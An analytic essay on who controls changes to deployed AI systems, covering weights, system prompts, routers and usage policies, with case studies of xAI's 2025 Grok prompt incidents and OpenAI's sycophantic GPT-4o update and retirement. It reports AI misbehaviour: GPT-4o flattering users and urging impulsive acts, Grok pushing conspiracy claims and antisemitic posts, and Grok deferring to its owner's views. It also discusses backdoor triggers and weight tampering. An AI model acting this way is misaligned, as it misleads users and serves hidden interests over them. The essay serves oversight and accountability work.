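# Who can change a deployed AI system: control of model weights, updates and definitions of harm

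## What can be changed in a deployed AI system, and by whom

A deployed AI system is a trained model in public or commercial use, together with the software and rules around it. Examples include OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude. After release, the company that runs the system can still replace the model, rewrite its instructions, send some conversations to a different model, or revise the rules on what it should refuse. A small number of employees can usually make any of these changes, which may affect millions of people who had no part in the decision. The governance problem is how to divide that power so that nobody acting alone can misuse it or make a serious mistake with it, without making urgent repairs too slow.

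### The layers of a deployed system

A model's weights are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output. Only staff with access to the training or release systems can change them, either by training the model further or by replacing the weights file. Retraining is slow. OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it aims its written behaviour rules up to three months ahead of what its models do, and warns that training can lag behind the text. Replacing the file is much faster. In *AI Integrity* (2026), a report on tampering with AI systems, Banerjee and Aarne argue that crude edits to weights are fairly easy to spot because random noise, for instance, causes a sudden jump in the model's error compared with copies saved during training. A carefully trained replacement may not cause such a jump, so for that case they recommend checking the file in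 service against a signed reference.

The system prompt, the standing instructions an operator gives a model before the user's message, can be changed without any training. Anyone with permission to write to the file can edit it, and the edit can take effect with the next conversation. Outsiders can see only some of these edits. Anthropic's *System prompts* page gives dated versions of the prompt for its Claude apps, but for current models it covers only one version, used in some chats with web search turned off. Anthropic does not publish the versions used in other chats. OpenAI can also insert its own instructions into applications that other firms build on its models. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public rulebook for model behaviour, those firms may not know that the instructions exist, and the model should keep the wording private by default.

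Engineers can adjust the filters and routers around a model without changing its weights. A filter is a separate program that checks a request or a reply and can block it, and a router chooses which model will answer. In September 2025 OpenAI began testing a router that moved emotionally sensitive conversations to a different model. Signs of acute distress were one trigger, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025). In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the router switched models message by message and that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked. Some paying users were furious. They could not turn the routing off, and, as TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* noted, it was not very clear when a switch had happened. The model they had picked had not changed, but a different model answered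 some of their messages.

The usage policy differs from the other layers because it binds people, setting out what customers may do with the service. A new clause changes no output until someone enforces it or builds it into another layer. The company alone writes the policy. OpenAI posted its latest revision on 21 October 2026, to take effect on 20 November. Its *Usage policies* (2026) include a dated changelog, a link to the previous version and a way for customers to appeal enforcement they think is wrong.

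A policy's changelog can leave out changes to its wording. In October 2025 OpenAI reworded its policy to bar tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, unless a licensed professional was suitably involved. Rumours spread that ChatGPT could no longer discuss medicine or law. OpenAI denied any change in the model's behaviour, and The Decoder's *ChatGPT’s behavior on medical and legal topics stays the same* pointed out that earlier policies had contained similar warnings. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025) reported that ChatGPT still drafted contracts for anyone who asked. The clause has since changed again and now covers people who build or offer AI tools that give such advice to others. OpenAI's changelog doesn't mention licensed advice at either date. Old copies of the policy are better evidence,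 and outsiders can keep them. ConductAtlas (2026), an archive of company policies, compared OpenAI's June and July 2026 versions closely enough to flag a change in apostrophe style.

The harm definitions underlying all of this are the written or trained rules that determine which requests, outputs or risks count as harmful. OpenAI's main public statement of them is the Model Spec, which assigns each rule a level of authority. Nobody can override a "root" rule within a conversation, and only OpenAI can supply or alter "system" rules. Firms that build on the models can switch off "developer" rules, users can switch off "user" rules, and context alone can displace a "guideline". A harm definition therefore covers both what is harmful and who may relax the rule. Readers can compare published editions of the Model Spec, but they can't see everything behind it. OpenAI acknowledges that the public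 version may leave out detail and that some detailed policies could themselves contain dangerous information.

### One change, from request to release

OpenAI has published its rule on medical advice with a sample case, in which a user reports dizziness and loss of vision after standing up too quickly. An acceptable reply explains that this typically comes from orthostatic hypotension, a sudden drop in blood pressure, and adds common causes and advice on when to see a doctor. The bare reply "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule. Suppose an employee wants a stricter rule, under which the assistant names no condition until it has asked about fainting, chest pain and medication. The change could plausibly follow OpenAI's published procedure for rules, combined with the release controls recommended in an article from ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security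 staff.

Any employee can request the rule, but a request alone is not enough to get it adopted. A manager who controls the agenda could also leave the request unaddressed.

Next someone drafts the wording and sets the authority level. The existing rule has developer-level authority, so the maker of an app for doctors can override it. Moving it to system level would prevent every app maker from overriding it, and a reviewer focused on dizziness might easily miss the edit. Staff from several departments approve the final text, but OpenAI does not specify how many must agree or whether one objector can block a change. An executive with the power to overrule the group could force the rule through or reject it at this stage.

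The approved text still has no effect until someone adds it to the system prompt or trains it into the model's weights. A line in the system prompt could work the same day. An employee with write access to the prompt could also have added that line without any of the earlier steps, which is roughly how unapproved instructions got into xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025. Training the rule into the weights takes longer and involves more people. Staff write sample conversations, train the model and test it, and whoever sets the pass mark can block the change or let it through. The choice of tests matters as much as the pass mark, because a model that asked someone having a heart attack three questions before mentioning an ambulance would get a perfect score on a test that counted only premature diagnoses.

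The last check on a new version is the approval to release it. ISACA recommends that this approval come from a named person, not a shared mailbox, for any model that affects customers or money. If that person's credentials are enough to release the new version, they can release one that failed its tests. If the system requires a second approver, both people must approve the release, so either can block it. After the release, an on-call engineer may be able to restore the old version alone. Most companies would want that in an outage, but a rollback is also a change to the system, and in this case it would remove a safety rule.

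### The basic safeguards

Change management requires each change to have a stated reason, a test, an approver, a record and a way to reverse it. This makes changes traceable, but one person could still propose, test, approve and record the same change.

Separation of duties addresses that weakness by splitting the steps of a sensitive task between people so that no one can complete it alone. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *SoD* says that the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. Multi-party authorisation applies the same principle through a technical rule that lets an action run only after a set number of authorised people approve it. In the two-person version, any authorised user can start the action, but a different one must finish it. The principle also applies to changes that AI agents write. DeBardeleben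 (2026) argues in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that the process proposing an action should not be its only approver and auditor. By that reasoning, a second copy of the same agent is a poor choice of second approver.

Logging means recording who did what, and when. In a tamper-evident log, a reader can detect that someone has deleted or altered an entry. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-5* reproduces a US government security control which says that staff who administer access should not also administer the audit. Otherwise, the same person could grant access and delete the log entry for it.

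Rollback returns a service to an earlier version. It works only if the company has kept that version and knows how to restore it quickly enough to help during an incident, so ISACA advises rehearsing and timing the procedure beforehand.

### Theft, tampering and permission

Much of the discussion of AI security concerns theft. Copying the weights breaches their confidentiality but leaves the deployed model unchanged. Tampering breaches integrity, meaning freedom from secret or unauthorised modification, and can give users an altered model even if the weights never leave the company's servers. Banerjee and Aarne argue that government and industry have given integrity too little attention. Defences against theft and tampering overlap only partly, because barriers to copying files out of a data centre do little to stop tampering by an employee who is authorised to modify files there. An attacker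 could also tamper with a system without changing the weights, for example by replacing the system prompt with one containing a trigger phrase that activates a hidden behaviour someone trained into the model earlier.

The ISACA article opens with a case of poor integrity control in which someone put an unchecked model file into a company's pipeline. Two weeks later, a customer support assistant was leaking account details to anyone who sounded convincing. The article does not name the company, so the case is more useful as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens.

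The definition of integrity does not cover authorised changes that are unilateral, meaning that a single person or organisation can make them without the consent of anyone else affected. If an employee edits the system prompt without permission, the change is unauthorised, and access controls and logs exist to catch it. If a chief executive openly orders the same edit under company rules that allow it, the change is authorised and there is no security breach. Safeguards that the chief executive controls will not prevent this change, and users may suffer from it just as much. Banerjee and Aarne come close to this problem when they treat executives as a special kind of insider threat. Senior leaders can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence the internal reviews that might have stopped them.

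A whole company can also act unilaterally. Twenty people at OpenAI might approve a new clause in the usage policy without any customer's agreement. Adding approvers inside a company protects against a rogue or careless colleague but gives outsiders no say.

### For and against central control

The best argument for letting only a few people control a deployed system is speed. In 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify nationality in real time, so, as DeBardeleben recounts, it briefly suspended both models for everyone. A company that had to consult its customers first could hardly have complied as quickly. The drawback was that Americans, whom the order did not cover, also lost access.

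Defenders of central control also argue that when one person decides, everyone knows who is responsible for the result. This seems to me too weak a reason for sole control, because one person can be named as responsible even when a second person must also sign off.

The first argument against central control is that people make mistakes. OpenAI says it uses a wide circle of reviewers because nobody can hold all of a model's behaviours, its training process and the consequences in their head. Abuse is rarer but could do more harm, given what executives can override. However, Banerjee and Aarne concede that many of the measures they recommend for dividing control slow developers down, and that companies resist them for that reason. Some can also backfire, as when splitting knowledge of the data filters among separate teams makes insider sabotage harder but gives more power to the few people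 who understand the whole pipeline.

The argument from speed is much stronger for stopping a system or restoring a version that has already passed its tests than for introducing something new. A company could reasonably let one engineer switch off a feature at three in the morning but require several people to approve its replacement, although customers who depend on the feature may consider the shutdown itself harmful.

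ISACA suggests that companies record, for every model they run, who can change it and who can roll it back. Consent and visibility belong on the same list. Access matters more here than job titles, and agreement has to include people outside the company where the change affects them. For any change to a deployed system, then, there are four things to find out:

1. Who could make the change?
2. Who had to agree to it?
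3. Who could see it?
4. Who could reverse it?

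## Grok: changes to the system prompt at xAI

Grok is the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. It has its own app and also replies publicly on X, Musk's social network, when a user tags @grok. A bad line in its system prompt can therefore affect what a large audience reads within hours. xAI had three such failures in 2025. It blamed an employee for those in February and May and leftover code for the one in July. xAI promised three safeguards after the May incident, and the July failure, less than eight weeks later, is unusually direct evidence of how well they worked.

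### February: an instruction about Musk and Trump

In February 2025, a user who posts on X as Wyatt Walls published screenshots of the system prompt for Grok 3, which xAI had released about a week earlier. According to VentureBeat, the prompt included an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Walls could read the instruction because xAI did not try to stop Grok from repeating its prompt.

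Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder who led its engineering, confirmed that the instruction was real. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reported his explanation that an employee had thought the change would help and made it without asking anyone. xAI reversed the change after users pointed it out. Babuschkin added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", that Musk was not involved, and that the system was working as it should.

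Benjamin De Kraker, a former xAI engineer, asked publicly whether people could change Grok's prompt without review. Babuschkin's account implies that at least one person could. xAI did not name the employee or say when they added the instruction, so outsiders know roughly when it was removed but not how long it was in effect. Their only evidence that Musk was not involved is Babuschkin's statement.

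### May: the edit at 3:15 a.m.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot that replies to users on X. For several hours, Grok answered questions about HBO's name, a baseball player's salary and a photograph from a dog show by discussing "white genocide" in South Africa, a claim that Musk often repeats and the country's government strongly denies.

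People could notice the change from Grok's replies without reading the prompt. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist who tried Grok that day, told the Associated Press that the replies made nearly identical points whatever the question (Newsday, 2025). She concluded that someone had hard-coded the answer and mistakenly made it appear far more often than intended. If she is right, a more careful edit that affected only questions about South Africa could have lasted much longer.

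xAI gave its explanation late on Thursday, nearly two days after the change. It described an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and said that someone had circumvented its existing code review. xAI did not identify the person, publish the wording or explain how they got past the review. Grok produced what it presented as the text of the instruction for the social scientist Zeynep Tufekci, but Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* warned against relying on it, since chatbots make things up.

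It is a little unclear when the incident ended. On 15 May, after the South Africa replies had died down, Grok cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. Four days later, *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) noted that xAI had not said whether the same edit was responsible. US lawmakers who wrote to the company in July understood that xAI had blamed the edit. Their letter, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), also asked which of the promised checks xAI had put in place.

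### July: retired instructions come back

The July incident followed changes xAI had made openly. On 4 July Musk announced that the company had improved Grok significantly. According to PolitiFact, xAI added lines to the published prompt over the holiday weekend, instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. The published version also required Grok to substantiate such claims. Fortune (2025) was already covering the new wording on 8 July, the day Grok posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

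xAI blamed retired instructions rather than the new lines that many people had blamed. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces the company's account. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to code upstream of the bot restored a set of these old instructions. xAI then ran ablations, removing parts of the text and testing again, and identified three instructions that did the damage. They were a description of Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", an instruction to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and an instruction to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to xAI, the three together led Grok to put engagement ahead of its core values and to echo hate speech already in a thread.

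The update was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. on 8 July. xAI did not identify a culprit this time. In August its head of legal affairs told members of Congress that the posts came from "a bug, plain and simple", Jewish Insider reported. In its public statement, the company did not say who had written the retired instructions, who had approved the code that revived them or why it had not found the problem in testing. According to the copy of that statement in *Groks instructies*, xAI evaluates the performance and behaviour of changes to @grok before releasing them.

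The three lines may not have been the whole cause. The developer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quoted at the time, argued that a change of prompt could not push other companies' models into racism and Nazism. On that view, the prompt only brought out behaviour that xAI's training had left possible. xAI maintained that the failure was independent of the underlying model. It had the access to test this, but it also had a motive to blame an accident in old code rather than its training or the changes Musk had just promoted.

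### The three safeguards

xAI's promises after the May incident were to publish Grok's prompts, to stop employees from changing them without review and to set up a monitoring team that worked around the clock.

**Publication.** xAI began posting the prompts on GitHub, a site that stores files with a history of their changes, so that the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok". This would not have prevented any of the three incidents. In February, users could already get the prompt from Grok itself, which is how they found the offending line. xAI updated the repository by hand, so the May edit would have appeared there only if someone posted it, and whoever evaded the reviewers was unlikely to do so. In July the repository was already public, but Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about not being afraid to offend people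 had never appeared in its history.

Publishing prompts is much more useful for changes that a company makes deliberately and acknowledges. xAI had kept old versions online, so The New York Times could apply Grok's past prompts and ask each version 41 political questions. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* gives one example, a question about whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. With its May prompt, Grok declined to answer without "neutral statistics". In June, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. With the prompt of 6 July, Grok answered that the left was associated with more violent incidents.

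By 11 July, Grok's answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third, according to the Times article quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which lacked the editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers to the same questions. This is good evidence that the prompt caused much of the slant, but the mixed direction of the changes suggests that adding a few sentences gives only rough control over a model's politics.

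Mandatory review before any change would probably have stopped the February edit, since the employee had consulted nobody, provided the reviewer was willing to reject a line that protected the company's owner. In May a review process already existed, and someone got around it. Staff can bypass review if they can still write directly to the live prompt, so to make it binding, xAI would need to require more than one person to authorise each change. The company promised "additional checks and measures" without specifying them, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has done this.

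The July failure exposed a gap in what xAI had promised to review. The harmful text reached Grok through an update to other code, which a rule about edits to the prompt would not necessarily have covered. A useful check would examine the complete instructions that the model receives after all the code has run. Even that check would not restrain Musk, because the reviewers worked for him. He had promised the change that brought political lines into the prompt in early July, and nothing suggests that those lines broke any company rule.

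A 24-hour monitoring team cannot prevent a bad change, but it can reduce how long the change lasts. It would have been a weak defence in February, when sources were missing from answers but the replies could each have looked normal. The May incident is the strongest argument for such a team, because someone on shift at 3:15 a.m. with permission to restore the previous prompt might have ended it in minutes.

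xAI's own timeline for July is discouraging. It says it noticed bad replies on the morning of 8 July, yet the update stayed live until about 3 p.m., at least three hours later. That day the @grok account credited X's "millions of users" with helping the company to spot problems quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025). The team may not have existed yet, or it may have lacked the authority to switch the bot off. xAI has not explained which.

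### What a published prompt leaves out

A published prompt shows the wording a company says it uses and, if the history is complete, when that wording changed, but it does not show the model's weights. After xAI withdrew the February instruction, Grok remained more guarded about Musk and Trump. In tests in April, it no longer called them major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected further training or some other control. When someone asked for openness about those controls too, Babuschkin replied "Good point".

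The published prompt also leaves out filters. On 8 July xAI said it had acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it, but a reader of the prompt could not have learned how that block worked or what else it caught. Grok may also have prompts other than the published one. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* reported in 2025 that Grok's website was leaking the instructions for characters that included a therapist and a conspiracy theorist. The conspiracy theorist's instructions were to persuade users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

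Readers must also trust that xAI is using the prompt it published. Asking the chatbot to recite its prompt is a partial check, but proof would have to come from the system that runs the model. The check worked in February, when Babuschkin confirmed what users had extracted, but it can fail in ways that are hard to interpret. In July 2025 a subscriber to Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, reported that it would not reveal its prompt. Willison first took this for a deliberate block, then learned that it might be a display fault, and later added that some of the recited text might have come from a web search for the ordinary Grok 4 prompt.

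### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a political question. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, reproduced this at the first attempt. When he asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and then answered "Israel". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked a similar question and found that 54 of Grok's 64 citations concerned Musk. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, also found Grok looking up Musk's views when it asked whether humans should colonise Mars.

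The behaviour varied. One user saw that Grok instead searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", Grok ran broader searches and returned a long comparison of both sides.

Nothing in the system prompt explained why Grok looked up Musk's opinions. The prompt called for sources representing all parties, and neither it nor the search tool's instructions mentioned Musk. Willison's best guess was that the model often looked up Musk's opinion when a user asked for its own because it had the information that xAI built it and that Musk owned xAI. xAI gave much the same explanation on 15 July, saying that when asked what it thought, the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions and looked for what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

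As a stopgap, xAI added a line to the prompt requiring answers to "stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. In a note in the published file, xAI said that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). The company was thus using the prompt to hold back a tendency in the model's weights.

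xAI's explanation is plausible, and the uneven results fit it better than they fit a deliberate rule. Still, anyone who had only the prompt to go on could not have told an accidental habit from a trained one. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a paper on models with a hidden disposition to serve one actor, cites what appears to be this case. Here, at least, Grok displayed its searches to users. A model that had absorbed Musk's opinions during training would have had no need to search.

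### The repository in late 2026

In November 2025, xAI and Anthropic were the only two of the eight developers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) that published system prompts for their leading models.

The prompts are still on GitHub, but xAI has not kept them up to date. The account, now named SpaceXAI, lists the last update to the prompts as 18 November 2025, though it shows updates to other projects on 10 September 2026. SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026) reported the release of Grok 4.6 in August 2026, and Grok 4.7 followed in September. It seems unlikely that the company has left the prompts it uses unchanged since November 2025, because it revised them several times in one week of July 2025. In a 2026 post, Willison called Anthropic the only major AI lab that publishes the prompts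 for its chat products.

In July 2025, Willison proposed that the repository update automatically whenever xAI deployed a new prompt. Under that system, the 14 May edit and its wording would have become public within minutes. The retired instructions of July might still have gone unpublished, because they entered through other code, unless the system published everything the model received.

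## GPT-4o: an update, a rollback and a withdrawal at OpenAI

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model from May 2024 to August 2025, a period that *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) counts as 451 days. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made the model flatter people, and in August it removed the model from ChatGPT. It had to reverse both decisions within days. Employees at xAI had changed Grok's prompt without approval, but nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI broke a company rule in either case.

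### The April 2025 update, stage by stage

The April update made GPT-4o sycophantic. It praised users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and urged them towards impulsive acts. OpenAI explained the failure in a short post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and then at greater length in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

The problem arose in training, where OpenAI has a model write answers, scores them with a set of reward signals and adjusts the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The April update combined several changes, including one that rewarded the kind of answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

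Staff then tested the finished candidate in offline evaluations, which use stored questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, and company researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance, but nobody had yet turned that work into a release test.

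Internal experts also talked to the model, a step OpenAI calls a "vibe check", and some reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. Separate safety evaluations could block a launch. They mostly covered malicious users and answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide, so a model that told ordinary people what they wanted to hear could pass them.

OpenAI's last check was an A/B test, which gave the new model to a small share of users and compared their reactions with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But the test was not fully independent of the training, because OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up ratings and had just trained the model to earn them. Users who enjoyed the flattery would have rewarded it in both training and the test.

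OpenAI had good numbers, but some experts were uneasy about the update. It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The New York Times gave a harsher account, which Khaleej Times reprinted as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the candidate, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable*, The Decoder's summary of the same investigation, says that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but that management approved it anyway to prioritise engagement.

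If the Times is right, staff had already found the problem by hand, so the missing test matters less than OpenAI suggests. On either account, the people best placed to notice the problem could advise against the launch but not stop it.

### Five days from release to rollback

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it on Friday. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they edited the system prompt, which quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults.

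The episode lasted about five days, in a product that 500 million people used each week. OpenAI did most of its monitoring after the rollout was complete. Limiting the update to a small share of users over the weekend would have exposed fewer people, but OpenAI might still have missed the problem if it had judged the longer trial by the same ratings.

The Decoder reported that OpenAI's rollback restored the March version of GPT-4o, which also had problems with sycophancy.

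### What OpenAI promised

In its May post OpenAI committed itself to several changes in how it releases models:

- It would treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good.
- Spot checks would carry more weight in the final decision.
- Some updates would first go to volunteers in an opt-in "alpha" phase.
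- Sycophancy tests would become part of the release process, alongside broader offline evaluations and better A/B tests.
- Staff would test more thoroughly whether models followed the Model Spec.
- OpenAI would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

OpenAI made the last promise in response to a separate mistake. It had not announced the April update prominently because it expected the update to be subtle, and its release notes did not describe the changes in enough detail.

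There is decent evidence that OpenAI now announces small updates. Its *Model Release Notes* include an entry for 10 February 2026 about the response style and quality of GPT-5.2 Instant, the sort of change the company might not have mentioned before. It also kept a promise from its April post to let users choose among default personalities. By January 2026 they could pick a style such as "Friendly" and adjust the model's warmth and enthusiasm.

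The promise to block launches is much harder to check. The public normally wouldn't know about a launch that OpenAI stopped, and a bad one that got through would show only that the new process can fail. Three months after the May post, the public did see OpenAI withdraw the model itself without warning.

### From removal to retirement

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and withdrew GPT-4o and seven other models from ChatGPT. Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, pointed out that OpenAI gave no notice period. Once an account received GPT-5, it lost the old models, and its old conversations reopened in the closest new equivalent. One aim was to spare people a confusing menu of models, which had left many using the year-old default.

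Users complained immediately. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said GPT-4o would return for Plus subscribers. By 12 August it was back in the menu for all paying users, and Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future withdrawal.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February, 15 days later. That is hard to call plenty of notice. In its policy for developers, OpenAI uses two weeks as an example of the short notice it may give for preview models, and it advises businesses not to rely on those models unless they can move quickly.

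Developers reach the same models through the API, the interface by which their software sends requests to OpenAI, and they had more time:

| What OpenAI withdrew | Notice given | Withdrawal | Length of notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, first removal | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | None |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, final retirement | 29 January 2026 | 13 February 2026 | 15 days |
| chatgpt-4o-latest, the API copy of ChatGPT's version | 18 November 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 3 months |
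| Two dated API versions of GPT-4o | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |

OpenAI also gave organisations more time with GPT-4o than individuals. According to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers could keep using it inside Custom GPTs, the tailored assistants they had built, until 3 April 2026, seven weeks after everyone else lost access. Under OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*, those workspaces can still switch on some older models for a limited transition period, but GPT-4o is no longer among them.

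OpenAI justified the retirement partly by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. It did not say how it had calculated the figure. If the base was similar to the 700 million weekly users Willison mentioned in August, 0.1% would be around 700,000 people. Free users had been unable to choose the model since August, so if OpenAI counted them in the base, the share among people who had the option was higher.

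### What users objected to

The protest gathered on X under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13% described dependence on it for work or other practical tasks, and some did both. One person had used the model as a partner in a creative business and called its sudden loss a huge blow. Another had given it a name and felt that no other model could be the same character.

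Lai also found that 27.7% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice used the language of rights, consent or a say in decisions, compared with 14.9% of the rest. The share rose to 51.6% among posts that said OpenAI had "forced" or "imposed" the change, but there were only 31 of these. Grief showed no such pattern. The association is suggestive and fits the idea that a less abrupt withdrawal would have drawn less protest even if people had missed the model just as much.

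Another reading is that the #keep4o campaign was mostly grief. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) argues that research on companion apps supports seeing it as a reaction to a broken attachment rather than a rational assessment of lost capability. That probably describes many of the posts. It fits the work-related complaints less well, and some people objected for practical reasons. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025), a comparison of Japanese and English reactions, quotes a user who found that the new model struggled with reasoning and wished the old one were still an option.

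Wu's study covers a much longer period, from August 2025 to March 2026, and 61,846 original posts in 38 languages. Of the posts that made an explicit demand, 46% called on OpenAI to explain itself or take responsibility, and 42% called for access to GPT-4o to be restored or maintained. About 21% opposed interventions in the model's behaviour, such as the routing of sensitive conversations. Only 12% called for fairer transitions, and fewer than 4% for long-term preservation or a copy that users could run themselves.

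These percentages are provisional because Wu used a language model, GPT-4o mini, to sort the posts and has so far published agreement checks only for the reasons people gave, not for their demands. Wu's posts came from 6,270 accounts and Lai's from 381, so neither study can show what the typical former user of GPT-4o thought. They are better evidence of the views of the most committed users, many of whom wanted both the model and an explanation of the decision.

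### Version pinning and its limits

ChatGPT users can choose by name among the models OpenAI offers, but OpenAI can change which model a name refers to. The April update was called "GPT-4o", like the version before it. API customers can request a dated release, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, and keep using it until OpenAI shuts it down. A developer using that release would not have received the sycophantic update.

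Developers can pin only the versions that the provider chooses to date. In March 2025 OpenAI said it planned to bring the improvements in ChatGPT's GPT-4o to a dated API model. Wu found that it had still not done so by August 2026, and that the newest dated release was still the one from November 2024. Developers therefore could not pin the later version, which many people were campaigning to keep. They could reach it only through chatgpt-4o-latest, which OpenAI removed four days after GPT-4o left ChatGPT.

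Model names ending in "latest" refer to different models over time. On 7 October 2026 OpenAI switched chat-latest to a newer model, as it does when ChatGPT changes. Developers whose software used that name got the new model without changing their code.

Even a dated version of a model lasts only as long as the provider allows. OpenAI currently promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or compliance requires less. It gave six months for GPT-5 but only three for the dated versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 that it will shut down in January 2027, and it published no reason for the difference. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, at least one user complained of a shutdown "without required notice". Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by paying for dedicated capacity, which helps large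 firms more than small ones.

The provider can also change its promises about when it will retire a model. In autumn 2024 Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy offered at least six months' notice for most models and guaranteed that each new one would stay available for at least a year after launch. The current policy offers 60 days' notice. For each active model, Anthropic still publishes a tentative date before which it does not expect to retire the model. It gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2026.

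Providers also differ in what happens on a model's last day. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so an unprepared customer's application breaks. Databricks, a platform that resells access to other companies' models, instead began redirecting calls for Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash to version 3.8 on 19 November 2026. The application keeps running, but on a model its owner may never have tested. The redirect is probably better for a customer service bot, but an outage may be safer for a system whose owner had to validate one particular version.

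Some cloud platforms set their own retirement dates, and Anthropic warns customers on those platforms not to rely on its emails for notice. Customers who pin a model version must also trust the provider to keep running that version, unless outsiders test for unannounced changes. Customers who get notice have time to adapt but can't refuse the change, whereas a buyer as large as the Pentagon can bargain over approving each new version.

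### Why developers retire models

Cost is the reason for retiring models that developers explain most clearly. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* says that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in line with the number served. Ten lightly used models therefore take up far more capacity than their popularity would justify. OpenAI similarly says that retiring models lets it concentrate on maintaining the ones most people use. Its email announcing a round of API shutdowns for 2026, reproduced in a forum post titled *Deprecation notice*, cited reliability and simpler model selection.

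Safety is the more contentious reason. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency, and presented GPT-5 as better at avoiding unhealthy reliance. In November a member of its technical staff who posts as "roon" called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would die soon. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reported the view that the campaign to save the model was itself evidence of the problem, because GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people that they resisted its retirement.

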